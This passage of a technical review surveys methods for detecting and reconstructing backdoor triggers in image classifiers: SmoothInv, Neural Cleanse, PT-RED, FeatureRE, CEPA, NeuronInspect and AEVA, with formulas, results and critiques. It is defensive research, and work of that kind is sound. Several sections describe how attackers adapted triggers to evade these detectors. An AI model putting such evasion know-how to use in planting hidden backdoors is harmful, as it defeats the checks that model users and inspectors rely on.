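These calculations assume a patch that stays in one place. A warp barely changes an average of training images. It replaces the value at each pixel with one from a fraction of a pixel away, which makes the pixel brighter in some photographs and darker in others. Over many photographs these changes mostly cancel, leaving only the difference between two nearby points of the class average, which is small because the class averages of CIFAR-10 are very smooth. If neighbouring pixels of the average differ by 0.01, the warp moves everything by half a pixel, and a tenth of the class carries the warp, then the average changes by 0.0005, a small fraction of the standard error.

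Noise averages are unlikely to reveal a backdoor triggered by a warp, because the network has probably learned a relation between neighbouring pixels, such as a slight bend or blur along edges. That relation doesn't require any particular pixel to be bright or dark, so it has little effect on the mean.

Input-specific triggers cancel out when images are averaged, for a simpler reason. The attacker's second network generates a new pattern for each image, so one pattern may brighten a pixel that the next darkens.

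A patch placed at random positions keeps its colours, but averaging the images dilutes them. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 900 positions, so it covers any given pixel away from the border in only 1% of the poisoned images. Even if a quarter of the class carries the patch, the average at such a pixel shifts by about 0.001, less than half the standard error.

A fixed faint overlay survives averaging because it pushes each pixel towards the same colour in every poisoned image, but its effect is small. An overlay at a tenth of full strength changes a typical pixel by about 0.05. That shifts the class average by a detectable 0.0125 if a quarter of the class is poisoned, but by only 0.0005 if 1% is.

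### Rebuilding a trigger from one photograph

Averaging adversarial images of photographs may also fail to produce a readable picture, because the changes that raise a class's score in an ordinary network tend to look like random speckle, even when they work very well. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) addresses this with a method called SmoothInv. It averages the network's response to many noisy copies of a single photograph, so the objects in the picture stay where they are.

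Let F(x) be the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes for image x. The smoothed classifier G adds N different samples of Gaussian noise to x and averages the results:

G(x) = (1/N) × Σ F(x + δᵢ).

SmoothInv then works as follows:

1. Start from one clean image x, pick a candidate class, and set the change p to zero.
2. Compute how each pixel of p affects −log G(x + p) for that class, which is small when the smoothed classifier gives the class a high probability.
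3. Move p in the direction that lowers this loss. If the overall size of p (the square root of the sum of its squared values) exceeds a limit ε, shrink p back to that limit.
4. Repeat 400 times. The picture x + p should then show something like the trigger.

Sun and Kolter used 40 noise samples and found that 10 were usually enough. Smoothing helps because much of an ordinary network's sensitivity to single pixels is accidental and changes when a little noise is added. Averaging over the noisy copies suppresses this accidental sensitivity and keeps the features the network responds to in all of them. Sun and Kolter also tried a version in which a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, cleans each noisy copy before it goes to the classifier.

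None of the four backdoored networks in the test was trained on CIFAR-10. One, with a polygon as its trigger, came from TrojAI, a public collection of networks for testing backdoor detectors. The other three were ImageNet classifiers. Each rebuilt trigger was judged by adding the change p to other clean images and counting how many the network then assigned to the target class. The method was compared with the same search without smoothing and with Neural Cleanse, which normally looks for a pattern that works on a whole set of clean images but here had only one image.

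| Network and trigger | Attacker's trigger | Neural Cleanse | Search without smoothing | SmoothInv with denoiser | SmoothInv without denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, polygon | 100% | 12.2% | 36.0% | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| ImageNet (two classes), square of 30 by 30 pixels | 54.0% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet, nine pixels | 99.3% | 0% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, one pixel | 79.7% | 0% | 84.9% | 93.9% | 99.5% |

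The figures are averages over ten starting images. For each image, Sun and Kolter kept the best result from eight combinations of noise level and size limit, so the figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. The search without smoothing also did well on the two smallest triggers, so smoothing made the most difference on the other two networks.

On all three ImageNet networks, the trigger rebuilt without the denoiser works better than the attacker's own, though only slightly in the nine-pixel case, so it can't be an exact copy. One reason is that the one-pixel trigger changes an image by about 1 on the scale of ε, while the search could use 5 or 10. The pictures were still informative. For the TrojAI network, SmoothInv drew a concentrated green region on the object in the foreground, matching the attacker's polygon in colour and position. For the nine-pixel and one-pixel triggers,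 it produced sharply contrasting pixels in the top left corner, where the attacker had put them. For the larger square, which the attacker had placed at random, it drew scattered patches in some of the square's colours. Starting images of pure white or black also worked for the nine-pixel trigger, as a blank picture had for Borji on MNIST.

The version without the denoiser did better on all four networks, although its smoothed classifiers are almost useless on clean images. With moderate noise, the nine-pixel network's accuracy on clean images fell from 69.3% to 2.8%, but the trigger still worked 94.9% of the time. The noise nearly erased the legitimate classes but not the trigger, which helps an inspector who wants to see only the trigger. The two-class network's result is harder to interpret, because its clean accuracy fell to 0% and its trigger's success rose to 100%, which would also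 happen if the network gave every noisy image the target label.

SmoothInv can also identify the target class without anyone looking at the pictures. A change built for the target class also worked on other images, while a change of the same size built for an ordinary class hardly transferred. This difference identified the right class in all four networks. Sun and Kolter left detection itself to future work and gave no false-alarm rate for clean networks. Checking many classes with the denoiser is also slow. One picture took 340 seconds on one graphics processor with 10 noise samples, so one picture for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take almost four days.

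An attacker who knows about SmoothInv might try to make the trigger fail under noise. Sun and Kolter tried this in two ways. First, they used a square of random noise as the trigger. This defeated the version of SmoothInv with the denoiser, presumably because the denoiser removed the trigger along with the added noise. The version without the denoiser still rebuilt a trigger that worked 65% of the time, or 91% with a larger size limit. Second, they trained networks to classify triggered images correctly whenever noise was present. This weakened the attack, reducing the nine-pixel trigger's success rate to 92.6% and the one-pixel trigger's to 45.8%. On the nine-pixel network, SmoothInv still found a change that worked 88.8% of the time.

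The method searches for a limited change added to the pixel values, which describes a patch well. It can't find warps or colour filters like those in photo apps. Sun and Kolter suspect that other triggers would need a different search space.

### Scoring pieces of a reconstructed picture

In *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery*, Chang, Gao and colleagues (2024) also reconstruct pictures from the network, but they use a program to search the pictures for the trigger. They tested CIFAR-10, MNIST and ten classes of ImageNet. They observe that reconstructions from simple data may be clear and recognisable, while those from complex data are often blurry and hard to interpret.

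They make 20 reconstructions per class, each by starting from random pixel values and repeatedly applying the same kind of sign-of-gradient step that Borji used. They first work on a small picture to settle its broad features, then enlarge it in stages and add detail. They randomize the number of steps at each stage because different starting points otherwise tend to produce similar pictures.

The program cuts pieces out of the 20 pictures instead of averaging them. It slides a 12-by-12-pixel window over each reconstruction and pastes the window's contents onto 100 clean images, ten from each class. It then computes the average loss for the class the piece came from. A low loss means the piece makes the network assign almost any image to that class, as a trigger would. If the window moves one pixel at a time, it has 441 positions in each of a CIFAR-10 network's 200 reconstructions, which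 gives 88,200 candidates.

Some pieces pass this test without any backdoor because they contain enough of a class's ordinary features to make the classifier assign other images to that class. Chang and colleagues call these pieces natural triggers. To remove them, the program keeps the 20 candidates with the lowest loss, merges those that overlap closely in the same picture, and discards any piece without similar-looking counterparts among the rest. A planted trigger should appear in many reconstructions and vary less between them than natural triggers do.

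The last stage turns the surviving candidates into a probability that the network has a backdoor. For this the inspector trains two reference networks, one clean and one with an arbitrary trigger. The program measures how much reconstructions differ within the clean network, and how much they differ between the clean network and the backdoored one. It then measures the distance e between the suspect reconstructions and those of the clean network. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

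P(backdoor | e) = P(e | backdoor) / (P(e | backdoor) + P(e | clean)).

Chang and colleagues tried three network designs, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which adds adversarial images with correct labels to the training set. This gave six clean and six backdoored networks per dataset. On MNIST, the estimated probability was 1.0000 for every backdoored network and at most 0.12 for the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.86 for the backdoored networks and at most 0.24 for four of the clean ones. For the other two clean networks, the filtering removed every candidate, which the method treats as a sign that the network is clean. Chang and colleagues did not report these probabilities for ImageNet.

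All the verdicts are correct with a cutoff of 0.5, but the weakest one depends heavily on the assumption of even odds. If an inspector believed that only one network in a hundred had a backdoor, the probability for the CIFAR-10 network at 0.86 would fall to about 0.06. The networks at 1.0000 would probably still look suspicious, but the figures are rounded too much to show how suspicious.

A second experiment tested whether the recovered pieces resembled the real triggers. Chang and colleagues pasted the pieces onto clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained the networks further on these images and on clean ones. If a piece is close to the real trigger, this should train the network to ignore the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the real triggers worked at least 99.9% of the time before this training and between 1% and 20% of the time after it. They still worked at least 74% of the time after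 further training on clean images alone, and between 24% and 100% of the time when patterns from Neural Cleanse replaced the pieces. On ImageNet, the method reduced the success rates to between 0.2% and 17%, although Neural Cleanse did better there on some networks. The extra training also lowered accuracy, from 90.3% to 83.9% in one CIFAR-10 network, but training on clean images alone lowered it by about as much.

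Adversarial training made the reconstructions less noisy and easier to interpret, which fits Sun and Kolter's reason for smoothing, but it lowered the accuracy of one clean CIFAR-10 design from 90.9% to 78.8%. An inspector also can't count on adversarial training, because the attacker decides how to train the network. Smoothing can be used on a network that someone else has already trained.

These results apply to visible patches that look the same in every image. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training set, and the method assumes that the inspector knows roughly how large the trigger is. The window covers 14% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.3% of an ImageNet image. Chang and colleagues think they saw no natural triggers on ImageNet because such a small piece can hardly change the classification by itself. The method still needs a clean network for comparison, as Borji's distances did, but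 the inspector can train one on a separate set of images and doesn't need the suspect network's clean predecessor.

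## Neural Cleanse and the size of the smallest trigger

The reconstructions described so far must be recognisable, either to a person or to a program that compares pieces of pictures. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, also rebuilds a possible trigger for every class, but it compares only the triggers' sizes. If one class needs a much smaller trigger than the rest, the inspector suspects a backdoor into that class. The rebuilt trigger can be an unreadable blotch, so the method does not depend on a class having a recognisable picture.

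### The short cut into the target class

Consider the smallest change that makes a digit classifier label any image as a 4. In a clean network, this change has to outweigh everything that distinguishes a 0, a 7 or an 8 from a 4, so it probably has to redraw much of the picture. If an attacker has planted an all-to-one backdoor into class 4, a few bright pixels are enough. Wang and colleagues describe the backdoor as a short cut into the target class and express the idea as an inequality. Let δ(t) be the size of the smallest change that sends images of every other class to the target class t, and let |T| be the size of the attacker's trigger. Then

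δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every class i that is not a target.

The left half holds whenever the trigger works on images of every class, because the smallest change that works can't be larger than the trigger itself. The right half, that |T| is much smaller than δ(i), is an empirical claim. Attackers usually keep triggers small to avoid notice, but nothing guarantees that every clean class needs a large change.

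### The search for a mask and a pattern

Neural Cleanse uses the patch formula given earlier, with a mask m and a pattern Δ, but lets each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a candidate class t and collect clean images of the other classes.
2. Add a trigger to each image x by computing x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.
3. Adjust m and Δ by gradient descent to minimise ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|, averaged over the images.
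4. Record the final |m|, and repeat for every class.
5. Compute the anomaly index of each |m|, and flag any class that lies below the median with an index above 2.

Here f(x′) is the network's output and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss for class t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger shrinks while more than 99% of the images still reach class t. The search needs to allow partly covered pixels because gradient descent can't switch pixels on and off, although a real patch covers each pixel completely or not at all.

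For an opaque patch, |m| is the number of pixels covered, so a 4 by 4 square has size 16. A faint pattern can have a smaller size even if it covers far more of the image. With a white pattern, a mask value of 0.01 brightens a mid-grey pixel by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying that value to half the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image gives a size of about 5.

### The original tests

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on MNIST, the GTSRB traffic signs and three face datasets, but not on CIFAR-10. They trained four networks with a backdoor triggered by a white square in the bottom right corner of the image. Poisoned images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. Two more networks came from an earlier study, in which the attackers designed the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons. The sizes below are the |m| of each trigger.

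| Network | Classes | Attacker's trigger | Rebuilt trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| VGG-Face, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| VGG-Face, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

Every rebuilt trigger was smaller than the attacker's, as the inequality predicts, and each worked at least 97.5% of the time. In the first four networks, the rebuilt triggers appeared in the same corner as the white square. In the two VGG-Face networks, they differed from the attacker's triggers in position and appearance, so a working trigger need not resemble the attacker's.

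All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all five clean networks had an index below 2. There are only five clean networks because the two backdoored VGG-Face networks share one clean original. Wang and colleagues take an index above 3 to mean that the network is infected with a probability of more than 99.7%. But 99.7% is the share of normally distributed values within three standard deviations of the centre, not the probability that a network is infected.

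The YouTube Face results also suggest that the normal distribution predicts the number of outliers poorly. It would place about 29 of 1,283 clean classes more than two standard deviations below the median. The clean network had none there, while the backdoored one had 23 in addition to the true target. Wang and colleagues consider such false positives harmless because the flagged classes are unusually easy to attack and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable for someone who wants to repair a network, but it doesn't help an inspector who has to say whether anybody tampered with it.

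The repair is some evidence that the rebuilt triggers capture the backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained each network for one more pass over a sample of clean images, after adding the rebuilt trigger to a fifth of them and keeping their correct labels. This reduced the success rate of the attacker's own trigger to 6.7% or less in all six networks. Training on clean images alone left the success rate above 93% in the four networks with a white square.

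### Large triggers and many targets

A large trigger makes the target class harder to tell from the others. On GTSRB's 32-by-32-pixel images, the index fell below 2 once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. The limit was 18% of the picture on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a clean class seems to need a larger trigger when there are more classes to override.

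Backdoors into several classes also weaken the test, even when fewer than half of the classes are targets. Each extra small value lowers the median and increases the MAD. On GTSRB, detection became very difficult with more than 8 targets among the 43 classes, and on MNIST the limit was 3 of 10. The rebuilt triggers for the GTSRB targets were still all smaller than those for the clean classes, so an inspector could have noticed two separate groups in the raw sizes.

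Each search returns only one trigger. When Wang and colleagues planted nine squares at different positions, all leading to the same GTSRB class, one run found and repaired only one of them. Three rounds of detection and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

Searching every class in YouTube Face took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics processor. A faster version stops all the searches early and finishes only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and for 100 random classes, which it needs to estimate the normal spread. This took 1.3 hours and gave almost the same index, 3.92 instead of 3.91.

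### One search for each pair of classes

Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that moves images of all the other classes into the target class, but a one-to-one backdoor works on only one source class. With ten classes, a trigger that affects only automobiles moves at most one ninth of the images, or 11%. If the search has to move 80%, image changes that don't use the backdoor must account for at least 69 percentage points, and the resulting mask may be nearly as large as for a clean class. The search is easier if the trigger also affects other classes, but an attacker can limit this effect.

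*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) instead runs a separate search for every ordered pair of source class s and target class t. The method, now known as PT-RED, looks for a single change v to add to the pixels of every image of class s so that the network assigns most of them to class t. The search starts with v at zero, takes gradient steps that increase the average probability of class t, and stops as soon as 80% of the images are assigned to t. There is no penalty on the size of v, which stays small because the search starts at zero and ends early.

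The statistic for each pair is the reciprocal of the size of v (the square root of the sum of its squared values), so a backdoor produces an unusually large statistic. Ten classes give 90 statistics. A backdoor with a single target can affect at most nine of them, one for each possible source, so PT-RED sets aside the nine largest and fits a gamma distribution to the other 81. Leaving out the largest values would make the fit underestimate the upper tail, so PT-RED corrects for this by treating the 81 as values known to lie below a cutoff. It then computes the p-value of the largest of the 90 statistics and reports a backdoor if that p-value is below 0.05.

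When Xiang and colleagues fitted the curve to all 90 numbers instead of setting the nine aside, the backdoored pairs stretched its tail and no longer stood out as outliers. The method then missed about half of the backdoored networks.

### The test on CIFAR-10

Xiang and colleagues trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10, 75 backdoored and 25 clean. They used two triggers that are hard to see. One changed four randomly chosen pixels by about 0.3 in one colour channel. The other brightened every second pixel in a chessboard pattern by about 0.005, slightly more than one step on the 256-level brightness scale. A third group of 25 networks used a chessboard trigger that worked on images from all nine other classes. The inspector had 100 clean images per class.

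| Method | Four pixels, one source | Chessboard, one source | Chessboard, nine sources | Clean networks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-RED | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, default settings | 36% | 16% | 100% | 84% |
| Neural Cleanse, with squared mask values | 56% | 64% | 100% | 72% |

In the last row, a mask's size is the square root of the sum of its squared values instead of their plain sum. Both versions of Neural Cleanse caught every chessboard trigger with nine source classes, although a chessboard does not resemble a patch. This is probably because, as worked out above, a mask can imitate a faint overlay while staying very small. Neural Cleanse failed when the trigger had a single source class. Its default version also raised false alarms on four of the 25 clean networks, or 16%, close to the 21% calculated earlier for a one-sided cut at 2.

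PT-RED had to meet a stricter standard in the table, because a detection counted only if the method identified a correct source as well as the target. In the group with a one-source chessboard, it found the backdoor and its target in all 25 networks but twice identified the wrong source, each time choosing a class with heavy collateral damage. It raised no false alarms on the 25 clean networks, which is a good result, but a method with a true false-alarm rate of 11% would still do this about one time in twenty. All the one-source attacks used automobiles as the source, so the results are weaker evidence about other sources.

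Xiang and colleagues also made the chessboard six times as strong, and PT-RED still detected the backdoor in all 25 networks. The changes it found for backdoored pairs had an average size of 0.10, compared with 1.24 for pairs without a backdoor. The attacker's trigger had a size of 1.2, about as large as an ordinary change, but the search found that a chessboard one twelfth as strong also worked. A strong trigger therefore doesn't necessarily hide a backdoor from this kind of test.

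### What the pairs cost

PT-RED runs a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, so it runs 90 searches where Neural Cleanse runs ten. But each step of a PT-RED search runs the images of only one class through the network, while Neural Cleanse runs those of nine. If both methods use the same number of images per class and steps per search, the total computation is equal. In the experiment, PT-RED took 698 seconds per network and Neural Cleanse took 912, because moving one class's images to the target takes fewer steps than moving those of nine.

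Wang and colleagues had also considered pairs of classes, and tried them successfully on one MNIST backdoor. They estimated that computing time would rise by a factor equal to the number of classes, which is correct if every search takes the same time. The two estimates differ in how many images they assume. With 1,000 classes, Neural Cleanse can use a fixed sample of images from a mixture of classes, but a pairwise method still needs 999,000 searches. A network with 100 classes needs 9,900, which would take about 21 hours at PT-RED's measured speed of 7.8 seconds per search. Using fewer images can save some time, since PT-RED detected more than 80% of the four-pixel backdoors with ten images per class.

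PT-RED lets the inspector detect one-to-one backdoors and better estimate what is normal. It has 81 clean values to compare a suspicious class with, while Neural Cleanse has at most nine.

### Triggers that the search cannot express

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger covers pixels with a pattern, and PT-RED assumes that it adds the same perturbation to every image. If the attacker inserted the trigger in another way, there may be no small trigger of the assumed kind to find.

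Even a plain patch can cause this problem. To turn a pixel grey, PT-RED would have to add a positive amount in a dark photograph and a negative amount in a bright one, so no single v works for both. Pure black and pure white are the only exceptions, because clipping takes every pixel to the same value if the change is large enough. Xiang and colleagues found that the basic version of PT-RED fails on patches that replace the pixels beneath them. Neither method can reproduce a warp, because its effect on a pixel depends on the neighbouring pixels, which differ from photograph to photograph.

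An inspector could run a separate search for each kind of trigger, but attackers can always invent a new kind, so many researchers search the network's activations instead. A network that has learned to respond to a warp or a filter must at some point turn it into a signal that later layers can use, and this signal may be similar across images even when the pixel changes differ.

Xiang and colleagues tried the simplest version, which adds the common change v to the output of the first convolutional layer. It detected 88%, 100% and 100% of the backdoored networks in the three groups, with no false alarms on the 25 clean ones. It also worked on patches and a trigger that multiplied every second pixel by 1.02.

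Activations lack the limits that pixels have. A pixel's value lies between 0 and 1, and a small mask leaves most of the picture intact. In a typical network, multiplying one layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. A search can also reach any class by overwriting a late layer with the activations of a typical member of that class. Finding a change in the activations that produces a given class is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if the method restricts which changes count.

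### FeatureRE

Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, restrict the change to one that some alteration of the image can produce. Their method, FeatureRE (2022), is based on a pattern they observed in six kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10. Triggered images had nearly the same activations in the few neurons that matter most to the backdoor, whatever else the images showed.

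FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. For each candidate class it trains a small second network, F, that alters whole images, and it selects a mask over the activations. The search favours an F and a mask that meet these conditions:

- The altered image F(x) stays close to the original x.
- The activations under the mask are nearly equal for all altered images.
- The mask covers at most 5% of the activations.

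FeatureRE then takes clean images, replaces their masked activations with the average from the altered images, and runs the rest of the network. If the network assigns more than 80% of these images to the candidate class, FeatureRE reports a backdoor.

The CIFAR-10 test used 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each trigger, and ten clean images per class. K-Arm, which searches for a fixed pattern in the pixels, was evaluated with the same test.

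| Trigger | FeatureRE, backdoors found | FeatureRE, correct verdicts | K-Arm, backdoors found | K-Arm, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 of 20 | 98% | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Colour filter | 18 of 20 | 93% | 0 of 20 | 50% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 18 of 20 | 93% | 9 of 20 | 73% |
| Input-specific | 19 of 20 | 95% | 2 of 20 | 55% |

K-Arm made no errors on patches but missed most of the other triggers, which supports the objection to searching among pixels. FeatureRE wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean networks in each row.

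FeatureRE judges each class against a fixed success rate rather than against the other classes, so it doesn't need most classes to be clean. It correctly classified 18 of 20 networks in a test with all-to-all backdoors. However, it depends on several fixed limits. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy stayed at 90% or higher when these limits were changed moderately, but the limit on how much the masked activations may vary could need resetting for a network whose activations are on a different scale.

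An attacker who controls training and knows the method can also make the trigger's activations depend on the rest of the image. This reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy to 65%, not far above guessing. It also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a buyer might notice.

### CEPA

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, do without the second network. Their method, CEPA, gives every image x its own small change δₓ, so it makes no assumption about how a trigger alters pixels. It requires only that all these changes shift the activations in the same way. If f(x) stands for the activations of a chosen layer and μ for the common shift, the search minimises the average over the images of

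−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖².

The left term is small when the network gives class t a high probability for the changed image, and the right term is small when the change shifts the image's activations by nearly μ. CEPA alternates between adjusting the changes δₓ by gradient steps and setting μ to the average shift.

For a clean class, the search should find ordinary adversarial changes, which move each image into the class in a different way. Their shifts have little in common, so the average shift is small and the scatter around it is large. For a backdoor's target class, the shifts should be large and similar across images. Li and colleagues compute the length of the average shift, μ, and the scatter divided by that length, and convert both into anomaly indices across the classes.

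The tests covered one CIFAR-10 network for each of four triggers and one clean network, so the results don't provide a detection rate. The table shows the anomaly indices.

| Layer and statistic | Patch | Warp | Chessboard | Blend | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, length of μ | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| Layer 5, scatter ÷ length | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| Layer 13, length of μ | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
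| Layer 13, scatter ÷ length | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

At layer 5, both statistics detect all four backdoors, and the clean network scores well below 2. At layer 13, the chessboard backdoor is missed and the clean network scores 2.02. Li and colleagues suggest running several layers and reporting a backdoor if any index reaches 2, but that rule would flag their own clean network. Two layers, two statistics and ten classes also mean 40 comparisons. If these were independent and normally distributed, a clean network would have a 60% chance of at least one false flag. A higher cutoff on the length of μ would have separated the layer 5 results, but one clean network is not enough to set it.

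The search took about two hours for a CIFAR-10 network that was trained in 20 minutes. It took about 40 hours for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, even with only two clean images per class.

Li and colleagues also trained a network to make the trigger's shifts differ from one another. The attacker had to poison half of the training set, and the trigger still worked only 75% of the time, while accuracy on clean images was 83%. CEPA gave the target class an index of 46.36. But the attacker scattered the shifts in the second-to-last layer and the inspector looked at layer 5, so the test doesn't show how well CEPA would work against an attacker who scattered them in layer 5.

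## Heat maps and adversarial perturbations scored class by class

Borji needed a clean model to judge how odd a bias map was. Without one, an inspector can compare classes using a measure that means the same for every map, such as how much of the picture the map covers. NeuronInspect (2019) does this with heat maps of the pixels that influence each class score. AEVA (2021) uses adversarial perturbations and needs only the labels that the network gives to submitted images. Both rely mainly on the backdoor's influence being concentrated in a few pixels.

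### Three measurements of a heat map

NeuronInspect, by Huang and colleagues, starts from the saliency map, which shows how much a class score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It computes the map for the logit, because the probability of a class also rises when the other scores fall. It discards negative gradients during the calculation to keep only influences that raise the score. The inspector has only clean images, so the map has to show where the trigger would go.

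For each class, NeuronInspect computes three features of the heat map M:

- Sparseness is the sum of the map's absolute values, Σ|M|. It is small when the map highlights few pixels. (Huang and colleagues call the target's map the "least sparse", but they look for the smallest sum.)
- Smoothness is Σ|∇²M|, where the Laplacian ∇² measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. It is small when the highlighted pixels form a compact block.
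- Persistence compares the maps of several images. NeuronInspect turns each map into black and white with a threshold, combines them with an exclusive or, and counts the white pixels that remain. With two images, these are the pixels that only one map highlights, so the count is small when the maps agree.

The class statistic is the weighted sum

f = λ₁ × sparseness + λ₂ × smoothness + λ₃ × persistence.

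NeuronInspect flags a class if f lies below the median with an anomaly index above 2.

A fixed patch should make f small because the network detects it from the same few pixels in every image. The evidence for an ordinary class moves with the object, so the heat map for that class covers more of the image and changes from one image to the next.

The sparseness feature also seems to require scaling each map to the same peak, a step that the published formulas don't include. In the earlier MNIST example, nine trigger pixels had five times the weight of the other 775. The target class's absolute weights add up to 820, more than the 784 for a class with equal weights and no trigger. Scaling each map so that its brightest pixel equals 1 reduces the target's sum to 164, well below the other class's 784.

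Persistence contributed most to detecting the target class in a test on one GTSRB network. The weighted sum gave the target an index of 4.03. Sparseness alone gave 1.73 and smoothness alone 1.36, both too low to flag it. Persistence alone gave 2.90, but it also flagged two classes that were not targets.

### NeuronInspect's results and a retest

On MNIST, Huang and colleagues planted square triggers of 1 to 16 pixels, and the target class's index was between 3.64 and 6.67. On GTSRB, they tried two patterns in two positions at five sizes, for a total of 20 backdoored networks. In the table, a detection counts as correct only if the method flagged the target class and no other.

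| Trigger size on GTSRB | NeuronInspect, correct | NeuronInspect, index | Neural Cleanse, correct | Neural Cleanse, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 4 of 4 | 3.04–3.21 | 3 of 4 | 2.43–2.82 |
| 8 by 8 | 4 of 4 | 3.75–4.03 | 4 of 4 | 2.59–2.97 |
| 10 by 10 | 4 of 4 | 3.79–4.02 | 4 of 4 | 2.11–2.88 |
| 12 by 12 | 4 of 4 | 3.67–3.80 | 0 of 4 | 1.77–2.44 |
| 14 by 14 | 4 of 4 | 3.54–3.66 | 0 of 4 | 1.42–1.89 |

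NeuronInspect was also more than ten times as fast as Neural Cleanse, because it computes gradients once instead of running a long search. It took 3.8 seconds on MNIST and 54 seconds on GTSRB, while Neural Cleanse took 44 and 557 seconds. However, the evaluation included only one clean network per dataset, which provides little evidence about false alarms, and it did not include CIFAR-10.

NeuronInspect did much worse in an independent retest. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran NeuronInspect and Neural Cleanse against eight attacks, apparently on CIFAR-10, with ten backdoored networks for each attack. NeuronInspect's average index for the target class was between 0.41 and 1.28, below the cutoff for every attack. Neural Cleanse averaged above 2 for six of the eight attacks and reached 3.08 for the plain BadNets patch. NeuronInspect was again far faster, taking 46 seconds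 compared with about 1,800 for Neural Cleanse.

Part of the difference may come from the weights. Huang and colleagues set λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ to 0.1, 1 and 1 on MNIST and to 1, 1 and 10 on GTSRB. Pang and colleagues gave persistence 100,000 times the weight of the other two features. The right weights depend on the scale of the maps, and an inspector has no known backdoor to test them on.

The saliency map may also be unsuitable for some networks, because it measures the effect of a tiny change to a clean image. If a network responds only when most of the patch is present, brightening one pixel slightly does almost nothing, and the map shows no sign of the trigger.

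### Finding a perturbation from labels alone

Users can't access the gradients of a classifier on someone else's server. In *Black-Box Detection of Backdoor Attacks With Limited Information and Data*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021) proposed a detector that only queries the classifier. But it needs the classifier's confidence scores, as Guo, Li and Liu (2021) point out in *AEVA*. Their own method needs only the predicted label and 40 clean images per class.

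AEVA first simplifies the search that Neural Cleanse performs. Adding a patch with mask m and pattern Δ to an image x gives

(1 − m)·x + m·Δ = x + μ − m·x, where μ = m·Δ.

Guo and colleagues drop the last term and show that this changes the loss by at most a constant times the number of pixels in the patch. For each image, AEVA then looks for an added perturbation μ that minimises the loss for the candidate class t plus λ·Σ|μ|, a penalty that favours perturbations with few non-zero values.

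Minimising this requires a gradient, which AEVA estimates as follows:

1. Mix the image with a clean image of class t, and adjust the proportions by repeated halving until the network is on the verge of switching to t.
2. Add a small random perturbation uᵢ to the mixture and submit it. Record Sᵢ = 1 if the label is t and Sᵢ = −1 otherwise.
3. Repeat N times and compute (1/N) × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)·uᵢ, where S̄ is the average of the recorded values.

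This is very close to Borji and Lin's averaging of white noise, but it starts near the point where the classifier's answer switches. Roughly half of the noise therefore leads to each answer, which avoids the problem they had with rare classes.

Guo and colleagues use only 200 samples per estimate. In the linear example for CIFAR-10, the signal at an ordinary pixel value was 0.0144s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The random error with 200 samples is s/√200, or 0.071s, about five times as large. A colour patch of 4 by 4 pixels with five times the ordinary weight gives a signal of 0.061s, still slightly below the error. A single estimate is therefore mostly noise, and the search needs many steps, each only roughly in the right direction.

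### The global adversarial peak

For a backdoor's target class, the perturbation should be concentrated in the patch. Guo and colleagues prove this for a linear model fitted by least squares. As the number of poisoned images grows without limit, the weights outside the patch become negligible compared with those inside it. The gradient of a linear model points along its weights, so the perturbation is concentrated in the patch too. They prove a similar result for kernel regression, which approximates very wide networks. Both proofs describe an extreme case, since the attackers in their experiments poisoned only about 10% of the training set.

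The effect was less consistent in a real network. Guo and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a 4-by-4 square as the trigger, divided each perturbation by the sum of its absolute values, and recorded the largest resulting value, called the adversarial peak. They compared 1,000 perturbations for target and clean classes. About 47% of the target's peaks fell within the range of the clean ones, so one image is not enough to identify the target.

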